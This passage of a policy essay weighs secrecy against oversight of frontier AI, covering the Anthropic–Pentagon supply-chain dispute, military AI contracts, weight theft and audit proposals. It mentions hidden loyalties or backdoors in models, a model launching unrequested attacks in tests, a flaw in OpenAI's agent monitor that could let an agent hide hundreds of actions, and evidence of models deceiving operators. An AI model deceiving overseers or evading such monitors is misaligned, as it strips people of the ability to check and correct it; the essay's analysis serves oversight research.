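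Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

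Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, the government formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Yet the next day the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on contract language.

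Michael's four-page memo was the government's main justification. He warned that Claude was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or back doors, and that Anthropic might disable it during a military operation. This is essentially the worry about hidden loyalties, in this case that the model secretly serves its developer. The worry is legitimate for any supplier, but Anthropic provided evidence that it could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The Pentagon also tests each model before using it, and the record contains no explanation of why those tests would be inadequate.

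On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied one of the two laws, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

A month later, Anthropic lost a separate case about the other law, whose definition of risk covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

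Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Judge Lin had considered both incidents less significant. In the first, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped resolve the problem. In the second, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. The dissenting appeals judge thought that the second law required malicious intent too.

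Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

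For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, though Judge Lin's order still blocks the wider ban. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling could encourage the government to act against other contractors it dislikes.

A democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic's management. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. A company able to switch off an army's AI during a war would have alarming power, and company leaders are among the possible plotters in the coup report. The two limits in this dispute didn't give Anthropic that ability, but they let it withhold help from uses that the government considered lawful.

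The public could follow this dispute because Anthropic and the Pentagon argued openly and Anthropic then sued. If the whole negotiation had been classified, a developer could have given up both limits without outsiders knowing the limits had existed. Other companies also saw from the dispute how much they could lose by refusing publicly.

### Who can check the limits on a classified network?

Other developers accepted the phrase that Anthropic had rejected. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. Google did too. But the agreements differ in what each company can check once its model is running.

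OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the most detailed public account. OpenAI runs the model from its own cloud system, controls the safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI claims these arrangements let it independently verify that the Pentagon respects limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The agreement doesn't cover the NSA or the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement.

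The contract language OpenAI published is narrower than the company's summary of it. The model may not direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control, so the rule depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for the weapons policy, but it lists the surveillance laws without excluding later changes to them. OpenAI also argues that autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud arrangement rules out.

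Google's agreement appears to give the company less control. Its full details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, which relies on an account in The Information. The two sides reportedly agreed that the Pentagon shouldn't use the model for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But 9to5Google reported that Google has no right to veto lawful decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

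| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare | Mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | A monitor records risk scores but can't intervene | OpenAI decides | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
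| What the company can see | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores | Enough to verify the limits, by its own account | Unknown, but staff expected no view of isolated networks |

More than 600 Google employees had asked the company to reject classified work. One of the organisers called such work "by definition opaque" in a statement reported by The News International. They argued in their letter that Google couldn't monitor or limit its models on networks cut off from the internet, according to The Next Web. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent Google's deal with the Pentagon, called the deal's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

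OpenAI's arrangement looks the strongest of these on paper because someone outside the government can see how the model behaves. But even cleared OpenAI staff might find it hard to judge a request. If an analyst asked the model to match names with locations, the staff might not know whether the people were Americans or whether a court had approved the search. If they did find a violation, they could report it inside the company or to a cleared overseer, but they couldn't lawfully make classified details public. OpenAI could end the contract, but outsiders might learn only that it had ended.

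Inspectors general and congressional committees could check more than a company can, because they may ask what an operation was for. This would be easier if Congress wrote the limits promised in these contracts into law. Currently, an official who breaks such a promise may have breached a contract without committing an offence, and the only party with a right to complain may be a supplier that has a reason not to, because it wants the next contract.

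### One Western AGI project or several?

Some people have proposed that the United States and its allies combine their AGI work in a single project. Such a project would probably be highly secret, and it would bring the three risk factors together. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider how it would affect racing, security and power in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note.

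A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps only modestly. Regulation could also slow these companies down, and teams within one project might still compete. Competition has some safety benefits too, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond with its own central project, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could slow the American project. A government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

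A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend, and more money and government help to defend them. It would also be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would stop weaker thieves more reliably than it would stop China, which has the resources and the strongest motive to keep trying. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't help several companies reach the same standard, though they admit they aren't security experts.

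The main concern about a single Western AI project is that it could concentrate power. It would have no Western rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing, so it would be easier to build a hidden loyalty into its AI. It would have less commercial reason to sell its best models, which would leave the rest of the world further behind. It would also be closer to the government, because officials would have only one project to deal with. Its designers could add checks and balances, but the project might be able to ignore them once it was powerful enough. Competition forces companies to offer good products, and that pressure is harder to remove than a rule requiring a monopoly to share.

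Hadshar and Davidson therefore lean against centralising, though they stress that they are very uncertain. They think that whether either arrangement is done well matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central body might only train the basic models and test their safety, then share them with several companies to adapt and sell. They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. The government could get involved through contracts, and could require a company that got too far ahead to sell older models to its rivals.

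Their note is mainly about centralisation, which isn't the same as secrecy. A single project could publish its safety tests, and several companies could each work in secret. But rival companies might notice problems in each other's work, so merging them would do the most harm if classification already kept other outsiders from seeing that work.

### Thieves, misaligned AI and checks on companies

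If security is weak, outsiders such as a foreign government or a criminal group could steal the model weights and use the system for their own purposes, so protecting the weights is also a way to limit power. Outsiders could also take over a secret control mechanism. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that someone had replaced Q, a constant in Juniper's version of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Whoever made the change could probably decrypt some customers' traffic. These risks are a strong reason to guard the weights and never to build in a hidden loyalty, even for a supposedly good purpose, but a weaker reason to hide the rules about who may command the system, because a thief wouldn't need to know those rules.

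People who are more worried about misalignment might accept a higher risk of concentrated power in exchange for a slower, more careful project. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and say that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a central project would reduce the risk from misalignment by a fifth and raise the risk of a coup from 3% to 6%. Someone who puts the misalignment risk at 10% would expect centralising to lower it by two percentage points, which is less than the three-point rise in the risk of a coup, and so might oppose the project. Someone who puts it at 40% would expect an eight-point reduction and might support the project, even if the two agreed about everything else.

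That calculation assumes that the project would lower the risk from misalignment. If the project were so secret that few people could check its model, that reduction might disappear. The dangers of misalignment and a power grab also overlap, because a plotter who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have few people left to stop the AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

Governments can also keep their own secrets while strictly checking companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects private power stations and publishes most of its findings, even though the design of nuclear weapons remains secret. A similar regulator could inspect AI developers, look for hidden loyalties and stop company leaders from keeping the best systems for themselves. This would deal with a plot inside a company much better than leaving the company unregulated.

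Inspection would do less to prevent a plot among officials, especially if an intelligence agency carried it out. Such an agency has technical experts and can protect secrets, but it also has its own uses for models that are good at hacking or surveillance. From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph companies secretly gave military intelligence, and later the NSA, copies of international telegrams, many of them sent by Americans. The arrangement lasted so long partly because few people knew about it, and it ended as Congress began to investigate. An agency that both inspected AI developers and used their models would have a similar opportunity to get secret help from them, so someone independent of the agency would need to know what it had asked the developers to do.

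## Does the security gained make up for the oversight lost?

Secrecy that weakens oversight could be worthwhile if it prevents something worse, such as a hostile government stealing a frontier model. The case for securing model weights and keeping some training methods secret is strong, but the case for hiding what testers learn about a model's behaviour is much weaker.

### What a thief would gain

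Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power and data and years of know-how. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of all of it. According to RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and could retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked.

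GPT-6 Astra launched unrequested attacks in 29% of simulated runs when Britain's AI Security Institute tested it with OpenAI's filters switched off. Anyone who stole the model could also run it without those filters. A criminal group could use it for skilled hacking, and no company could cut off the group's access. A rival government could use it against American networks or study it to improve its own models.

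A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A thief needs chips and engineers to apply a stolen method, but could sell it without them.

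They list 44 ways to steal such methods. Experts at their workshop worried most about spying through people, including employees who give something away in casual conversation. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

### The recorder behind the television

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record private conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. Staff had found a recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss research, products and dealings with government agencies, and prosecutors say the engineer wasn't authorised to enter it. Security staff later found a similar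 device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

The allegations are unproven, and National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that the authorities have not publicly established that a foreign government took part or received anything. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage are both "realities", but Asianet Newsable noted that he didn't call this case state-sponsored.

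OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If prosecutors are right, he wanted to hear what people said in meetings. Neither locking a server nor hiding a safety test from Congress would protect those conversations. Background checks, control over who enters which room and regular searches for devices would help more.

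### A secrecy critic's case for more of it

Some support for stricter secrecy comes from Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written at length about the harm that government secrecy does. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, he argues that transparency can't stop Chinese spies, who he thinks are very likely targeting American labs already. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. He thinks the government should treat the leading labs more like private nuclear facilities than ordinary technology companies.

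He would leave low-risk models unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose information and test for safety, and the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new methods. For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

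Arnold is right that it's unreasonable to expect a company to beat a determined intelligence service alone. But a model would reach his top tier partly because it could plan, make its own decisions and hold on to its goals despite interference. Those traits also make misalignment more dangerous, and he doesn't explain who outside the secret group would see the model's tests.

### Rules that people can dodge, findings that people can use

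Publishing a threshold can help people evade it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller deposits to avoid the report, which Congress made a crime in 1986. An AI developer could evade a public threshold in a similar way, and an attacker who knew which requests trigger an alarm could keep to milder ones.

Volkswagen knew how regulators tested diesel cars, and fitted about 11 million of its cars with software that recognised the test and cut emissions while it lasted. A secret test would have been harder to cheat. But outside researchers, at West Virginia University, exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Secret tests and independent testers can therefore both make cheating harder, and keeping a test secret is no reason to exclude independent testers.

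Publishing some findings gives readers the means to cause harm. For example, anyone could use a published prompt that reliably makes a model explain how to build a weapon. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that they had set a drug-design model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They published the results as a warning, without the full list of molecules.

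### What needs a lock and what needs silence

These arguments justify protecting different things in different ways.

| What needs protection | What protects it | What outsiders could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Secure servers, and few people able to copy the files | Any test result |
| Training methods | Limits on who learns them, and on what staff publish or discuss | Results that don't reveal the method |
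| Instructions for an attack | Withholding the details | That the weakness exists and how serious it is |
| Test tasks and thresholds | Hiding the tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold | What the test measures and who runs it |
| Evidence that a model deceives people | Removing any details of the kinds above | Nearly everything else |

Security controls are well suited to protecting model weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can watch for unusual transfers, and most staff can use the model without being able to read the file. RAND contrasts this with the model's architecture, which an engineer could memorize and which many more people need to know.

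Protecting methods harms oversight more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The highest is meant to stop operations on which a leading state might spend up to $1 billion. At level 2, they recommend protecting whistleblowers to learn about security problems. Level 3 adds formal compartments with their own nondisclosure agreements. At level 4, a company would review what staff publish, restrict their foreign travel and plant slightly altered documents to trace leaks. At level 5, staff might need government clearances and might have to live on site.

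The higher levels could also suppress a safety finding, because a researcher would need permission to publish it and perhaps nobody outside her compartment would see enough to recognise the danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods deserve this protection, and the experts they consulted disagreed about when it justified lower productivity and less collaboration.

Strong security doesn't require secrecy about everything, though. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven security regimes in American industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. Of their four options for AI, they expect government-enforced standards to give the most security but also to burden companies the most. That option includes inspections, government attempts to break into the companies' systems, protection for whistleblowers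 and public disclosure of companies that break the rules.

### Would rivals race harder if they knew more?

Hiding progress from competitors might also make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explores this with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Taking more care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

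"Racing to the Precipice", which models a race to build the first powerful AI, found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger of an AI disaster. In the model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own.

For example, suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both do best by choosing a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

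Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team has nothing to lose by abandoning safety altogether, so the leader can afford only as much care as the size of its lead:

*s* = leader's capability − rival's capability

With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 90%. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

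The same example also weakens the case for hiding progress. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it does best by setting safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third, and the chance of disaster is again 67%. All the extra danger in this example comes from teams knowing their own capability, which no secrecy rule can prevent.

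Later models give mixed results. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), found that information about rivals can lower the risk as well as raise it. Transparency also has mixed effects in the *Racing to Ruin* model described earlier.

None of this justifies keeping information from overseers, because the danger in these models comes from competitors learning about each other, and an inspector or a congressional committee isn't a competitor. An overseer that could inspect both teams might make the race safer. If it could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.8, the chance of disaster would be at most 20%, whatever the teams knew about each other.

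Telling the public is riskier, because rivals hear it too, though evidence of deception would tell them little about a developer's progress.

### Who knew about the atomic bomb?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, tried to keep its work secret from both foreign rivals and the American public. It employed well over 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion, most of which Congress approved without knowing what it was for. In 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues told seven congressional leaders about the project, and those leaders helped pass the funding without debate.

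In 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in war spending began asking about the Manhattan Project. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave it alone, and he did. Truman learned little more as vice president. Stimson mentioned the bomb to him on the day Truman became president in April 1945 and briefed him properly 13 days later. Most of Roosevelt's cabinet had not known about it either.

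Soviet intelligence knew far more about the Manhattan Project than most of Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the first test. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, separately passed on information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, though they disagree about the figure.

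The Manhattan Project's security staff didn't realise how badly they had failed. An internal history from 1944 claimed that prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017). Security agents had gone to great lengths, with one working as a hotel clerk for more than two years, but the project still had more than 1,500 leaks.

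Some of the secrecy around atomic research probably helped. In 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. The wider secrecy may also have kept Germany from learning how far the Americans had got.

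Withholding the graphite measurement denied an enemy useful information and barely reduced oversight. The security benefit of turning away Truman's committee is less clear. A briefing would have added a few people to the thousands who already knew part of the secret, and the Soviet Union already had spies inside the project.

### What wartime secrecy did to invention

The patent office's wartime records allow a more systematic test, because the office made some inventions secret while similar ones stayed open. Between 1940 and 1945, it issued secrecy orders for about 11,000 applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. These orders worked much like today's, but the office lifted nearly all of them at the end of the war.

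In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross compared secret inventions with similar ones that had stayed open. He also checked whether companies that received secrecy orders changed the fields in which they sought patents.

The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. But they also restricted sales of the inventions, and other inventors built on them less often and later. Companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after most of the orders had ended.

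The comparison is imperfect because officials didn't choose inventions at random. They presumably picked important ones, which other inventors would normally have built on more than most, so Gross may have underestimated the loss. But the end of wartime contracts could have pushed companies into new fields, which would make secrecy look more harmful than it was.

For AI, the study suggests that secrecy can work and still hold back research. If testers found a new way that models deceive people, researchers elsewhere couldn't look for it in their own models or work on a remedy until they heard about it. Even a two-year delay could span several generations of models. The loss might be much larger or smaller than it was in wartime, though, because the wartime orders covered inventions, not test results.

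### When too much is secret

Secrecy would weaken oversight less if officials hid only information that an adversary could use, but they have a poor record of doing so. Michael Hayden, who led both the NSA and the CIA, recalled receiving a "Merry Christmas" email marked Top Secret. Hathaway cites William Leonard, who once ran the office that oversees the classification system and thought that more than half of classified information shouldn't be classified. The chairman of a House committee said estimates of that share ranged from 50% to 90%. These figures are informed opinions rather than measurements.

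Hathaway argues that excessive classification makes real secrets less safe. Agencies were creating roughly 50 million classified documents a year, more than the government could manage without contractors. Edward Snowden started copying NSA files while working for one of those contractors, Dell, and took about 1.5 million documents. Tens of thousands were mundane, but Hathaway writes that others endangered CIA sources. She thinks the government would have been much more likely to protect the important files if it had kept fewer secrets.

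Compartments can also prevent people from recognising a threat. The 9/11 Commission found that too much secrecy was a key reason the government had not detected the attacks in advance. CIA director William Casey moved about 80% of satellite imagery out of its special compartments so that the military could use it. A former official told Hathaway that, as far as anyone knew, nothing bad had happened as a result.

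Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and people hear about secrecy's failures more often than its successes, which may well stay secret. But the examples show that classifying more information can create new weaknesses. If officials classified every test of a frontier model, they would have to give many more engineers security clearances, and foreign spies could try to recruit any of them.

### A hypothetical ledger

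A calculation with invented numbers can show what the answer depends on. Suppose there is a 6% chance over some period that someone steals a frontier model with catastrophic results, and that secrecy cuts this to 3%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of dangerous misalignment and a 3% chance that someone abuses power through AI, and that either leads to a catastrophe if nobody notices it.

In the earlier example, which is also invented, the chance that everybody misses a dangerous fact rose from 24% without secrecy to 73% when secrecy weakened all four oversight channels. It fell to 37% when a strong overseer with security clearance then caught half of what the others missed.

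For misalignment alone, secrecy raises the chance of a missed catastrophe from 1.2% (5% × 24%) to 3.7% (5% × 73%), an increase of 2.5 percentage points. Preventing theft reduces risk by 3 points, so overall risk falls slightly. The table uses unrounded miss rates.

| Dangers counted | Cost of lost oversight | Gain from less theft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 5% × 49.7% = 2.5 points | 3.0 points | Secrecy ahead by 0.5 |
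| Misalignment and abuse of power | 8% × 49.7% = 4.0 points | 3.0 points | Secrecy behind by 1.0 |
| Both, with a strong cleared overseer | 8% × 13.1% = 1.0 point | 3.0 points | Secrecy ahead by 2.0 |

Someone who worries only about misaligned AI could support secrecy, but oppose it once they also consider the risk that the people in charge will abuse their power.

The last row slightly favors secrecy because it gives the overseer only to the secret system. Adding the same overseer to the open system would cut its miss rate from 24% to 12%. The oversight lost to secrecy would then be 2.0 points, still less than the security gained. The loss and gain would be equal if the overseer caught about a quarter of what everyone else missed. Even a quarter may be optimistic, since the secret court supervising the NSA's phone records took more than two years to learn that most of the phone numbers on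 an alert list didn't meet its rules.

### Which numbers reverse the verdict?

Several reasonable changes to the assumptions would make secrecy the better option again, even if we count both dangers and no overseer has a security clearance. The first row below is the starting point, and each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Cost | Gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | Openness |
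| The two dangers have a combined chance of 4%, not 8% | 2.0 points | 3.0 points | Secrecy |
| Company secrecy had already halved each channel's chances | 1.7 points | 3.0 points | Secrecy |
| Half of all dangers are impossible for anyone to detect | 2.0 points | 3.0 points | Secrecy |
| People fix only half of the dangers they discover | 2.0 points | 3.0 points | Secrecy |
| A theft does half as much harm as the other catastrophes | 4.0 points | 1.5 points | Openness |
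| Locked-down weights provide two of the three points gained | 4.0 points | 1.0 point | Openness |

If the other numbers stay the same, the security gained equals the oversight lost when the combined chance of misalignment and abuse of power is about 6%. People's estimates of these risks differ by far more than the gap between 6% and the starting estimate of 8%, so the starting estimate is weak evidence against secrecy.

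The last row is the most important because it separates the effect of securing the weights from the effect of hiding information. The starting estimate credits secrecy with the whole reduction in theft risk, including the part due to secure servers, which an open system could also have. If securing the weights cut the risk of theft from 6% to 4% by itself, hiding information would prevent only one more percentage point. Hiding information would then add more risk than it prevented even if only misalignment were counted, by 2.5 points to 1. If company secrecy had already halved each channel's chances, it would still add more risk than it prevented with both dangers counted, by 1.7 points to 1. Adding a strong cleared overseer only to the secret system would make the added and prevented risks roughly equal.

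That remaining point covers everything officials might hide, from training methods to evidence of deception. Training methods probably account for much of it, since they are useful to a rival and hard to lock up. Test results showing that a model deceives its operators probably account for very little, because a thief can't build anything with them. Hiding those results would therefore be worthwhile only if it did very little harm to oversight, but they are among the facts an overseer most needs.

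## Can secrecy be limited to what needs it?

Much of the secrecy can be limited to what needs it. A test report on an AI model usually mixes facts that would help an attacker with facts that wouldn't, and different readers can be shown different parts. It is harder to stop officials from calling a fact dangerous because it embarrasses them, or from choosing reviewers who won't object.

### Who should see what

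The table shows one possible way to divide the information. "Auditors" are outside experts accredited by a public body to see a developer's confidential records, and "agencies" are government bodies with security-cleared staff.

| Information | Security cost if public | Oversight value | Public | Auditors | Congress | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high | High for testing, low for reading | No | Use on site, no copies | No | Use on site, no copies |
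| Exploit details | High until fixed | Medium | After a fix, if safe | Yes | In closed session | Yes |
| Test questions | High | Medium | Retired questions | Yes | Samples | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | Medium | High | Categories, not the exact score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass or fail results | Low to medium | High | Yes, after a delay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of misalignment | Low without exploit details | Very high | The behaviour and how often it happens | Everything | Everything | Everything |
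| Incidents | Low to medium | Very high | A summary within weeks | Everything | Everything, within days | Everything |
| Names of trusted partners | Medium | Medium | Criteria and totals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal authority | Very low | Very high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Legal authority is the easiest category to disclose. A memo about which law lets officials delay a model would reveal nothing about the model to a spy, yet the government has withheld its legal reasoning as privileged.

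Whether to keep the names of trusted partners secret is harder to decide. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted roughly 100 organisations with early access in August, and a list of them might help a spy choose a target. But the number of partners, the number of rejections and the selection criteria would be of little use to a spy. Congress could see the names and check them for favouritism.

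### Public thresholds and secret tests

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some of the technical detail should stay classified. She wants the government to copy its approach to export controls. For decades, the American government has published limits in its export rules, such as an encryption product's key length or a computer's performance. Companies could tell from these limits whether the rules applied to them, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

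For AI, officials would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director reaches a decision. They would also publish a simple screening criterion, such as the amount of computing power used in training, so that a developer could predict before training ended whether it would face a review. The test tasks would stay secret, and the exact passing score could too.

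A computing screen goes out of date quickly. The usual American figure is 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the European one. If better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a developer could match that model two years later with an eighth as much:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2<sup>3</sup> = 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The later model would be just as capable but would escape review. Further training can also add abilities without much computing power. De Mooy therefore treats computing power only as a first filter, which officials would update and combine with tests of what the model can do.

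She would also limit what officials can do with the result. They could clear a model with or without conditions, limit who may use it, delay it for a fixed time to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named law. They would have to give written reasons for each decision, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, plus prompt notice of any restriction. If officials failed to report, someone would have to tell an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could make the scheme expire unless Congress renewed it.

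De Mooy also wants a model to be cleared for release automatically if the review period runs out. This would stop officials from delaying a release indefinitely without giving a reason, but it could also clear a dangerous model because the reviewers were short of staff.

### Research centres as assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both helps set the test for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

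One proposal is for the Defense Department to appoint assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The government approves cloud computing services in a similar way, with an outside assessor examining the service before officials authorise it.

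Under the other half of the plan, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and would have grounds to complain if officials turned it down and accepted a similar company with better connections.

These centres take no money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But they depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). If the Pentagon had already bought a model and wanted it approved, a centre that found a serious fault would disappoint its main customer. The plan also covers only the existing test of hacking skill, so officials would have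 to widen the plan before anyone looked for deception.

### Audits inside the developer's building

An auditor can study secret material without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive records to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise records too sensitive to share, though a summary by the model under audit would be of little use if auditors were worried that the model was deceptive.

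METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, tried a version of this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Each sent one researcher. Accompanied by OpenAI staff, the two researchers examined internal code and documents on company devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions.

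OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. The evaluators therefore had enough access to find serious faults without any reported leak, but readers could not judge what the summary left out.

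### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for such access, because the behaviour that led to the attack arose long before the final version, which is the one outsiders usually test.

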